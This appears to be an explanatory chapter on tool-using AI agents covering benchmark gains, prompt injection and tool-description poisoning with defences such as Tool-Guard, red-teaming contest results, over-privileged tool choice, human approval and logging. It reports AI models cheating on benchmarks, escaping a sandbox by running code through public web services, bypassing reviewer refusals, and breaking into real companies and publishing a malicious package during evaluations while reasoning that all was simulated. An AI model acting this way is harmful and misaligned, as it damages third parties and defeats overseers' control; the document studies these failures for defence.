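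The table below gives the scores of six models from 2026. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model from April, come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web summary of its results. The DeepSeek figures are the developer's own, collected in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*.

| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 |
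| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 37.8 | 51.5 | 13.7 |

Fable 5.1, from September, is the newest model here, though Anthropic has since replaced it with Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). With tools, Fable 5.1 gained 4.1 points, or about 100 more correct answers, which is roughly a tenth of the questions it got wrong without them. This is a net figure, so tools may have corrected more than 100 answers and made some others wrong, as web search did with the entity descriptions in section 3.

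The DeepSeek models, which start with less knowledge, gained much more. Because the test conditions differed, these pairs are weak evidence for the plausible idea that tools add less when a model already has more of the knowledge it could look up. Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens per question, and the scaffold condensed its context as it went. Fable 5.1 could use only 1 million, without condensing, so its smaller gain could partly reflect the lower token limit.

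Humanity's Last Exam is also an odd test of how much search helps, because it accepted only questions that a quick internet search couldn't answer. People mostly ask assistants about opening hours, prices, recent events and the like, where search probably helps much more.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

The exam has been public for almost two years, so a model with web access might find a page that discusses the questions. Anthropic blocks sites known to do so in both the search and page-fetching tools. It then uses Opus 5 to check the record of every run and flag any in which the model seems to have taken an answer from such a source. Anthropic marks confirmed cases as wrong.

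This checking seems to change the scores very little. After an improved detector found three more cases of cheating by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered that model's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. However, a detector may miss some cases, and a blocklist can't include a site that nobody has noticed.

Anthropic also restricted the fetch tool, which is meant for reading web pages, to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as those in search results. In internal testing, it had found that a model with an unrestricted fetch tool could run its own JavaScript by sending it through public web services. The code ran outside the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the model, and could make any web request. An evaluator who judges what a model can do from the names of its tools may therefore badly underestimate it.

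Other developers take different precautions. LLM Reference records that Meta blocked four sites when it tested Muse Spark 1.1, which scored 62.1%, and that DeepSeek didn't describe its tools in detail. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score on the list, 70.0%, but LLM Reference lists no scaffold for it. Its 5-point lead over Fable 5.1 could come from a better model, a better search tool or a shorter blocklist.

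None of these measures stops a model from answering from memory if the questions were in its training data. This would raise its score without tools, the first number in each pair, and make the tools look less useful.

### Tools or more computation

A model with tools usually does more work on each question, because it reasons again after each result. Models often do better when they can reason for longer, so part of any gain from tools might come from the extra reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic set the same limit of 1 million tokens with and without tools, but a model without tools has no results to read and probably uses far fewer tokens.

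Comparing scores at the same cost gives a better measure of what tools add. Anthropic ran Chartography at several levels of reasoning effort, with and without tools, and found that letting a model crop and analyse the image can be much more cost-effective than having it reason for longer. Extra computation therefore can't be the main reason tools doubled the score on charts. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic plots accuracy against cost with and without tools, which is more informative than the two headline scores because readers can compare results at equal cost.

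A scaffold can also use more computation by adding copies of the model. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a piece of software from the finished program and its documentation. A team of five Fable 5.1 agents reached a score of 0.6 about twice as fast as one agent, but used more tokens. The team had no better information about the software than the single agent had.

### Converting tools into training

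Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit for such improvements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training computation to get the same improvement without the tool. If a score rises by `b` points with every tenfold increase in training computation, and a tool adds `g` points, then

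`compute-equivalent gain = 10^(g / b)`

Suppose `b` is 10 points, a made-up figure for illustration. Fable 5.1's 4.1-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam would then match the effect of about 2.6 times as much training (10^0.41). By the same formula, its 43.6-point gain on Chartography would match the effect of about 23,000 times as much. That result shouldn't be taken literally, because the formula assumes that more training would keep adding points at a steady rate. It fails when a tool provides something that training supplies slowly or not at all. The gain on one task is also of little use for predicting the gain on another.

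Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training computation would match the gains from tools, prompting methods and scaffolds, using published results and running no new experiments. Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Any extra training they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

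Developers have published many more pairs of scores with and without tools since 2023, but these are hard to convert into equivalent amounts of training computation. Anthropic's account of how it trained Fable 5.1, for example, describes the data but not the amount of computation. The cost of running the model has become the more practical basis for comparison, since outsiders can measure it.

The main implication of the 2023 paper, whatever the exact multiples, is that a test without tools can understate what a model will soon be able to do, because someone other than the developer can add tools cheaply after its release. This matters most when a test is meant to show that a model can't do something dangerous. A low score is then reassuring only if the model had tools at least as good as those a determined user could give it.

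### The same abilities through different tools

Two sets of tools can give a model the same powers and still lead it to behave differently. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, tested this with agents that fix bugs in software. They built six setups that allow nearly the same operations:

| Setup | What the model gets | Main effect compared with the command line alone |
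|---|---|---|
| BashOnly | A command line | – |
| Atomic | A command line and simple tools to search, view and edit files | More consistent success |
| NLSearch | A command line and a search tool that accepts ordinary language | Looks at more of the code |
| Python | Only a tool that runs Python programs | Fewer steps and tokens |
| HypoTrack | A command line and a tool for recording hypotheses | Little |
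| Scratchpad | A command line and a tool for writing notes | Little |

Three models, Qwen3Coder-30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted 65 bugs ten times with each of six setups, for a total of 11,700 runs. Each model fixed about the same share of bugs with all six. An evaluator who looked only at that share would conclude that the choice of tools made no difference.

Xu and colleagues calculated how often nine attempts at the same bug would all succeed. For Qwen3Coder-30B, this rose from 2.0% with the command line alone to 9.4% with the Atomic tools. The stronger models improved by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Since the average success rate hardly moved, the Atomic tools probably made failures more consistent too, so that the model fixed some bugs nearly every time and others almost never. Xu and colleagues suggest that simple tools for frequent operations help weaker models avoid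 small mistakes that build up over a long run.

The search tool in NLSearch was another copy of the same model running ordinary search commands, so it had no access to anything the first copy couldn't find. Agents that could phrase a search in plain words still reached over 11% more of the relevant files, but they also reached more irrelevant material. Agents with Python did about as well using 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens, which fits the savings from code in section 6.

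HypoTrack and Scratchpad are almost placebos, since they let a model make extra calls without giving it new information. Their weak effect suggests that a tool doesn't help much just by giving the model somewhere to write.

The similar success rates also show why it is hard to take an ability away by removing a tool. A model that loses its file editor but keeps a command line can still edit files. To find out what a model can do without an ability, an evaluator has to remove every tool that could provide it.

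### Whether safety results carry over

Many safety tests consist of questions for a chatbot and need adapting before they can test an agent. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes how the European Commission and government bodies from Singapore, Japan, the United Kingdom and several other countries did this. The group wanted to improve its methods more than to rank models. It tested two models as agents on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages.

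When a chatbot test asked how to do something harmful, the group changed the request to "do this for me" and supplied the tools to do it. All the tools were simulated, which prevented real harm but made the tests less realistic. In some of the original tests, a language model made up the tools' results during the run. The group wrote fixed tools by hand instead, because made-up results would have varied between runs and spoiled the comparison between languages.

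Under Seah and colleagues' scoring rules, an agent's safety score can depend on how well it uses tools. When a request was malicious, an agent passed only by refusing outright. When a request was harmless but ambiguous, an agent passed if it asked for clarification or finished the task safely, and failed if it couldn't operate the tools. Tools that are hard to use could therefore lower an agent's safety score on the ambiguous tasks without making it less careful.

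In a larger experiment, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether safety scores change when a model works inside a scaffold. Six models from February 2026 took four safety tests, which measured social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. The first scaffold was ReAct. The second had several agents work together. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, sent them to separate workers and combined the replies.

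ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, which is about one more unsafe answer in every 14.

The map-reduce result probably has more to do with how the software split up questions than with the models' values. Many of the questions were multiple choice, and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options. The workers therefore answered an open question, and the final step had to match their replies to options the workers had never seen. When Gringras gave every worker the full question in a separate experiment, the scaffold made almost no difference. On multiple-choice questions, models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 with the scaffold and 772 without it. On open questions, they gave 837 good answers with it and 843 without it.

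The format of the question mattered far more. Models scored 19.6 points higher on sycophancy tests and 4.8 points higher on bias tests when the questions were open rather than multiple choice. A language model graded the open answers, while a program extracted the multiple-choice ones, so these gaps include any difference between the two grading methods. Gringras therefore treats them as differences in measurement and doesn't claim that the models became safer.

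The averages also hide opposite effects on individual models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer who knew only the average effect would have been wrong about both models. Gringras concludes that each combination of model and scaffold needs its own test, and the sycophancy results support this well. Opus 4.6 also helped build the test software, which could have affected its results, but the overall drop under map-reduce remained when Gringras excluded that model.

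All four tests judge what a model writes, and none measures whether it would send a file to the wrong person or delete one it should have kept, so they can't show how much a scaffold changes a model's actions. But if dropping a few answer options can move a score by this much, a good result from a chat test is weak evidence of how the same model would act with access to someone's email. Developers who add an action tool or rewrite a scaffold should rerun their safety tests on the new system, with the tools and permissions it will have in use.

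## How text from tools can redirect the planner

The developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls all reach a planner as one sequence of tokens. Labels mark where each part begins, but the model gives the parts different weight only because it was trained to, and nothing forces it to treat a tool result purely as information. It might follow instructions on a web page it downloads, which a conventional program wouldn't do. Prompt injection is text that someone places in material a model reads and that the model then treats as an instruction.

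Some instructions in tool results are useful, so developers can't just have the model ignore them all. An error message may specify a different date format, or a user may want the assistant to carry out the steps in a document. The model has to determine whether following a piece of text serves the user's request, and it can get this wrong.

### Before a call and after it

In the hotel example from section 1, suppose the page with the exchange rate also contains a request for AI assistants to recommend a particular hotel. If the model adds that recommendation to its answer, the page has redirected the model. The request arrives in a tool's result, so it can't have any effect until the planner runs the search.

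Now suppose the page is clean, but the calculator's description includes a request to look up the same hotel before any calculation. The planner reads this description before its first call and again at every later step, even if it never uses the calculator. *MCPTox*, a benchmark built on real MCP servers, calls this kind of attack tool poisoning. Developers often trust tool descriptions, although whoever runs an MCP server writes the descriptions of its tools.

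An attacker can use a poisoned description to get the planner to choose a harmful tool, with the same kind of persuasive wording that honest suppliers use to get their tools called. Once the planner calls the tool, the attacker receives the arguments and controls the result. A poisoned description can also change how the planner uses other tools.

Such text is already in circulation. The security company Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. It found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious, so the figure does not estimate the rate among MCP servers in general. It also reported that 82% were malicious in the first version it saw, so monitoring them for changes would have been too late.

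### Redirecting a plan without a call

*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) studies "cross-tool description poisoning." In the paper's example, a user asks for a transfer between two bank accounts. The planner also has a tool for backing up account information, which this task doesn't need. Text in the backup tool's description leads the planner to email the account details to an outsider, using a legitimate email tool. The planner never calls the backup tool, so a reviewer who read the trace would find the email but no sign of what prompted it.

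The team tested the attack on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with 76 tools. They altered the descriptions of about 40% of the tools in each area, choosing ones that planners rarely use, and tried to trigger sensitive actions such as sending money. This was a severe test, because an attacker who controlled one MCP server could usually alter fewer descriptions.

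The attack's success rate ranged from 4.1% with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the planner to 52.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It succeeded in 42 of the 97 tasks (43.3%) with GPT-4o, compared with 10.3% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. Shi and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, including the attacker's. All of these models are now old. The attack also reduced the share of users' own tasks that GPT-4o completed from 76.3% to 54.6%, although the researchers describe this effect as small.

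### Isolated planning

Their defence, Tool-Guard, divides the tools into two lists. At the start, the "others" list contains every tool and the "influenced" list is empty. At each step, the scaffold asks the planner for a next call twice, each time with the descriptions from only one list:

`a_1 = P(m; D_influenced)`

`a_2 = P(m; D_others)`

`P` is the planner, `m` is the user's request with the record of the run so far, and `D` is the set of descriptions in a list. The planner can also reply that no tool in the list is suitable. If only one of the two replies is a tool call, the scaffold takes it. If both are tool calls, the scaffold picks one by a fixed rule or at random. If neither is, the run ends.

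Before a tool call runs, a language model runs two checks on it. The alignment check tests whether the tool could help with the user's request, given the steps so far. The suspicion check tests whether the arguments come from the request or from earlier results. If the call fails either check, the scaffold moves that tool to the influenced list and the planner tries again. The planner can attempt the same call at most three times.

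In the hotel example, the calculator's description leads the planner to propose a search for the promoted hotel. If the suspicion check detects that the user never mentioned this hotel, the scaffold rejects the call and moves the search tool to the influenced list. Although the search tool did not cause the bad query, moving it lets the planner consider it without the calculator's description in its context and write the exchange-rate query that the task needs.

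The table compares Tool-Guard with five other defences, using GPT-4o. Drift and Progent each generate a security policy for the task and require the planner's calls to follow it.

| Defence | Attack success without it (%) | Attack success with it (%) | Normal tasks completed without it (%) | Normal tasks completed with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the system message | 42.3 | 19.6 | 80.4 | 76.3 |
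| Repeating the user's request after each call | 39.2 | 43.3 | 76.3 | 85.6 |
| Filtering out irrelevant tools | 42.3 | 10.3 | 78.4 | 69.1 |
| Drift | 20.6 | 24.7 | 76.3 | 68.0 |
| Progent | 32.0 | 19.6 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| Tool-Guard | 43.3 | 2.1 | 76.3 | 72.2 |

The rates without a defence differ because each row has its own undefended run, and probably also because the researchers tailored the attack text to Drift and Progent.

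Tool-Guard reduced the number of tasks on which attacks succeeded from 42 to 2, and the number of normal tasks completed from 74 to 70. The effect on normal tasks is uncertain because a difference of four tasks is within ordinary variation between runs. Over five runs with the defence, GPT-4o completed an average of 69.1% of normal tasks, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. The defence had a clearer effect on speed and token use. With GPT-4o mini, tasks took about 3.7 times as long and used about 1.45 times as many tokens.

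The protection seems to come mainly from the two checks. When Shi and colleagues kept the checks but removed the separate lists, the attack success rate remained at 2.1%, while completed normal tasks fell to 55.7%. Separating the tools therefore mostly keeps the planner useful after a check rejects a call. The prompt in the paper's appendix also casts doubt on the isolation, because it puts both lists in a single request, with an instruction to choose from one of them. If the experiments used that prompt, the poisoned descriptions stayed in the planner's context.

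Tool-Guard's two failures with GPT-4o came on tasks that resembled the attacker's goal, such as sending a colleague a summary of an article. Its suspicion check accepts any recipient or account number that appears in an earlier tool result. This is reasonable when only tool descriptions are poisoned, but an address planted in an email would pass, so only the alignment check protects against injection through tool results.

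### How well current models resist

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest hosted by the security company Gray Swan. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's AI testing body. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models that were using tools, writing code or operating a computer. They succeeded at least once against every model. Some models were much more resistant than others, and more capable models weren't always more resistant. Attacks that worked on resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but the reverse was less common.

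Developers test newer models on attacks collected from Gray Swan's contests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 1,810 such attacks, with the model's safeguards switched on. An attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's figures for 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark are 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The two companies may have used different sets of attacks, so these figures don't reliably rank their models. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on the external benchmark.

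OpenAI's internal test produced a much better result, with Astra resisting 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed only about 3% of the time, so Gray Swan's attacks were evidently more effective than OpenAI's. The internal attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models. OpenAI reports that in an earlier test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. But a model may resist the kinds of attack it was trained on better than new ones. CAISI found this with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks well but failed far more often against attacks written specifically for it.

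An attack's chance of success also depends on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% had still succeeded by then. Anthropic points out that browsers are particularly exposed because any page, advertisement or script can carry an injection, and the agent can take many actions that an attacker could exploit. Opus 5 resisted attacks in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. This is a large improvement, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a true failure rate of about 2%.

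### Where each defence acts

Training the model itself can in principle protect against injections in both tool descriptions and results, but the protection depends on the variety of attacks in the training data. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers retrained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on attacks from two automated tools. New attacks later succeeded against the version trained on 7,132 successful attacks in up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with up to 11 for the version trained on 4,282. The 40 tasks were known weak spots, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the team's four tests. The researchers attribute this to the attack tools mostly rewording a few tricks.

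The same team then rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques, and trained models to check whether each action served the user's request. Standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and Qwen3-4B completed slightly more normal tasks than before. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

Filters remove suspicious text before the planner reads it. They can miss an attack, and catching one may also discard information the user needs. Help Net Security reports that under one attack, an agent protected by a detector called PromptGuard finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks. Anyone who can add suspicious text to a document could therefore make such an agent ignore the document. Tool descriptions are also hard to filter, because a harmless one may refer to another tool, for example when a payment needs a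 separate identity check.

Another approach is to separate planning from untrusted text. A planner that fixes its whole plan in advance, as Chameleon does, can't add a step because of something in a search result, though it can't respond to legitimate surprises either. A planted result can still corrupt the information that later steps use, and a poisoned tool description can influence the plan itself because the planner reads it first. Tool-Guard was designed for poisoned descriptions and addresses them while letting the planner work step by step, but it does much less about planted results.

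The last defense is to limit what a redirected planner can do. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that training has made attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying any system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because even 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more skilled attacker will fail.

The argument for such limits is that they work even when nobody detects the attack. If none of the scaffold's tools can send email, injected text can't make the planner send any. But the limits must not depend on the text they guard against. Progent restricts a planner's privileges, yet it stopped fewer than half of the attacks in Shi and colleagues' test, where the poisoned descriptions included text meant to mislead its policy generator. Such text can't change rules that a person fixes in advance.

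Even good limits on a planner's tools can't prevent every harm. A planner with no action tools could still recommend the promoted hotel, because that takes only words. Some jobs also require the abilities an attacker wants to use. An assistant that answers email has to read messages from strangers and send replies. Its developer can restrict the recipients or require approval (section 10), but can't remove either ability without leaving the assistant unable to do its job.

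## What oversight of tool-using models has to cover

Limits on a planner's tools work only if whoever sets the limits knows what the tools can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) collected 177,436 tools that developers published on public MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026. It sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the model. Action tools made up 36% of the published tools but 65% of downloads by the end of the period.

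Their share at the start is less certain. AISI's paper gives 27%, while its web summary gives 24%, and neither explains the difference. Several other figures differ slightly, so the two accounts may use different versions of the data. The early figures are also based on far fewer downloads, about 80,000 in January 2025 compared with 14 million in February 2026. By either figure, the share rose by about 40 percentage points.

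A download records that someone installed a server, perhaps to try it once, not that a model called its tools. AISI has download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and it counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server offers 20 action tools and five that read data, one installation adds 20 uses to the action total, even if the planner only ever reads data. The study is therefore much better evidence of which tools developers have made available to planners than of which ones planners use.

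The number of servers that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later, according to the web summary. The paper puts the starting figure at 47 and reports 1,578 for February 2026. Many of the new servers handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be irreversible. Most action tools support less consequential work, such as administering computer systems.

Tools for open-ended settings, such as web browsers and command lines, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. They are harder to govern than single-purpose tools. The risk of a cryptocurrency tool is obvious, but a browser can download either a file the user needs or malware, so overseers can learn little from a list of permitted tools about what a model with a browser might do.

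### When the planner picks too powerful a tool

An over-privileged tool has wider access or more power than the task needs. If someone asks what is on their calendar for Tuesday, a tool that reads the calendar is enough. A tool that opens the whole office account, including emails and files, would give the same answer, but it could do more damage if the planner made a mistake or followed an injected instruction.

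Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how often models choose such tools. Let `p(t)` be the power of tool `t`, and let `U_i` be the set of tools that could complete the task and that the planner has not ruled out by step `i`. Choosing tool `t_h` is over-privileged if

`U_i contains a tool t_l with p(t_l) < p(t_h)`

The ToolPrivBench benchmark has 544 simulated tasks. Each comes with three ordinary tools and three that are more powerful, and any of the six can complete the task alone. The planner has five turns. At first, the ordinary tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection.

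Six of the 11 models chose tools with more privileges than the task needed in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made such choices much more likely. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13 tasks, and after trying two ordinary tools in 35 tasks.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. One such method cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This is understandable because ToolPrivBench contains no harmful requests. Training aimed directly at over-privileged choices worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with little effect on its general abilities.

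An approach that takes less work is to tell the planner how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on the same 544 tasks with eight models (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*). In one task, the planner must record an employee's new manager. The ordinary tools go through the personnel system, with its checks and notifications, while one of the powerful tools writes directly to the database. The researchers added a label to each tool's description, such as "write, cost 3/10" or "administer, cost 8/10". They also tested an instruction to use the least power necessary and to retry a failed tool before moving to a stronger one.

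The table's "too early" columns show how often a model used a powerful tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones. The "safe" columns show how often it completed the task without using a powerful tool. All figures are percentages of tasks.

| Model | Too early, no help | Too early, labels | Safe, no help | Safe, labels | Safe, instruction | Safe, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 11.8 | 14.0 | 24.4 | 31.2 |
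| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 21.5 | 39.5 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 18.8 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 19.9 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 69.1 | 41.4 | 63.4 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

Labels made models less likely to use a powerful tool too early, but often only delayed the choice. Without labels, Qwen3.5-397B tried to publish an article with one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each and then used the same powerful tool. ToolPrivBench's measure counts only the first run as over-privileged, although in both runs an ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. With both labels and the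 instruction, the model retried the first tool and succeeded.

The instruction alone produced more safe completions than labels alone on all eight models. Part of this advantage probably comes from the test's design, because the instruction recommends retrying a failed tool and every ordinary tool in this version of the benchmark works the second time. The instruction would help less with a tool that stayed broken.

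A model can score low on safe completion without behaving unsafely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped, often explaining that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. Many users would prefer this, but the test counts the task as incomplete. Part of Llama's improvement with labels isn't real, because it called tools that didn't exist and completed far fewer tasks.

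The labels mattered because of their content. When the researchers added typical response times in the same format, no model became less likely to choose powerful tools early, and DeepSeek's rate of doing so rose by 12.1 points. They also tested two models with 30% of the costs replaced by random numbers, and most of the benefit remained. A planner may therefore also follow a false label, so labels need to come from someone other than the tool's supplier.

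Even with the best combination of labels and instruction, five of the eight models completed fewer than a third of the tasks without using a powerful tool. Parkinson and colleagues therefore treat labels as an addition to enforced permissions. If the scaffold doesn't offer the database tool, the planner can't choose it after an error. For open-ended tools, permission rules have to cover the tool's arguments as well as its name. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes two systems that do this. Progent's rules cover both, and Conleash reuses a person's approval only for the tool and range of arguments that the person approved.

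### How many approvals a person can give

The other common control is to ask a person to approve a call before it runs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 15 systems that do this and found that most ask about single commands or calls. Claude Code, for example, asks before running each command on the user's computer unless the user has changed the settings.

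Having a person approve each call is practical for the two calls in the hotel example, but much less so for long tasks. If a session produces 300 requests and a person spends 10 seconds on each, approval takes 50 minutes. Many people stop reading the requests or turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions to run without approval, in some cases because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to decide. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

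A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that a person trusts the planner or has checked its work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes repeated approval partly to habit, fatigue and pressure to deliver. It suggests that approval requests should show whether the user could undo the action, with stronger warnings when they couldn't. This would also help reduce the number of requests. If only 15 of the 300 calls in the example change something that is hard to restore, a person could review each of those 15 for a full minute and take only 15 minutes in total.

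Reviewing tool calls one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining them. A planner may have permission to read customer records and to email a supplier, but not to send the supplier those records. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this with an approval screen that links each proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined effect.

Some systems ask a person to approve a whole plan instead of each call. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and again before submitting a finished code change. A person can easily take two decisions seriously. But a planner that works step by step may depart from its plan after an unexpected result, and the same plan can lead to different calls on different runs. Approving the plan therefore limits what the system does only if the scaffold also checks each call against the plan.

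Developers increasingly let another model review tool calls. OpenAI reports that on its internal test of computer use, with tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome 22.0% of the time without automatic review and 4.3% of the time with it. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell from 2.4% to 1.8%. Automatic review isn't affected by fatigue, but the study of user-written policies cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some cases of overreach when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

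A planner whose call is refused may reach the same result with another tool. OpenAI tested for this by giving models tasks that they could complete only by bypassing a reviewer's refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 0.29% of cases and Astra in none. These rates are low, but a scaffold that blocks the outcome itself, such as any transfer above a certain sum, doesn't depend on whether the planner tries to bypass a refusal.

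### What to record when a script makes the calls

To find out what a planner did, a reviewer normally starts with the trace. When the planner writes a script that calls the tools, as in section 6, its context doesn't contain a full trace. In Anthropic's travel-budget example, the planner receives only the script's final list of people who overspent.

Most of the rest is still available to the developer's application, as the table shows.

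| Information | In the planner's context | Available to the application |
|---|---|---|
| The script | Yes | Yes |
| Each request for a person's expenses | Only as one line in a loop | Yes, with its arguments |
| The expenses returned | No | Yes, because the application supplies them |
| The script's running totals | Only if the script prints them | Only if the script prints them |
| The final list | Yes | Yes |

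A reviewer with a log of only the planner's messages could not tell whether the script had counted a laptop as travel. To check, the reviewer needs the script and the data that each tool returned to it, and can then rerun the calculation and recover the totals.

The log also has to connect the calls to the script. In Anthropic's format, each request from a script has a `caller` field that identifies the script. If the application discards this field, the log contains 20 separate expense requests but doesn't show that one script made them. For scripts that change things, the log also has to record the time and result of each call. If a script crashes while sending emails, only those entries show who still needs one.

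The log should also include the tool descriptions the planner received, the results of its searches for tools, any refused calls, and who approved the other calls. When a provider runs a tool on its own servers, the developer needs the provider's record of calls to that tool.

Keeping all these records creates a privacy risk, since the travel log would duplicate the spending records of 20 employees. OpenAI offers some customers the option of having it retain none of their data. This protects privacy, but it may leave the developer's log as the only one.

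A log of the model's written reasoning can't replace a log of its actions. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring. Anthropic's 2026 incidents are a more serious example.

### When a test environment reaches the real world

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs, reported three incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later found a fourth.

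All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to it. Anthropic had also switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full abilities, and had not told the models which systems they were allowed to attack.

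Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. In four runs, it broke into that company's systems and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In each run it recognised that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. During the hour or so it was available, 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. Early in the run, it had written that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that everything was simulated.

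An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic reran it from points in the record of that run, the model usually continued the attack, so stopping may have been luck. In the fourth incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

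In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to think they were in a simulation. After investigating further, it withdrew that judgement in September and faulted the models for biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and for recklessness in pursuing the task.

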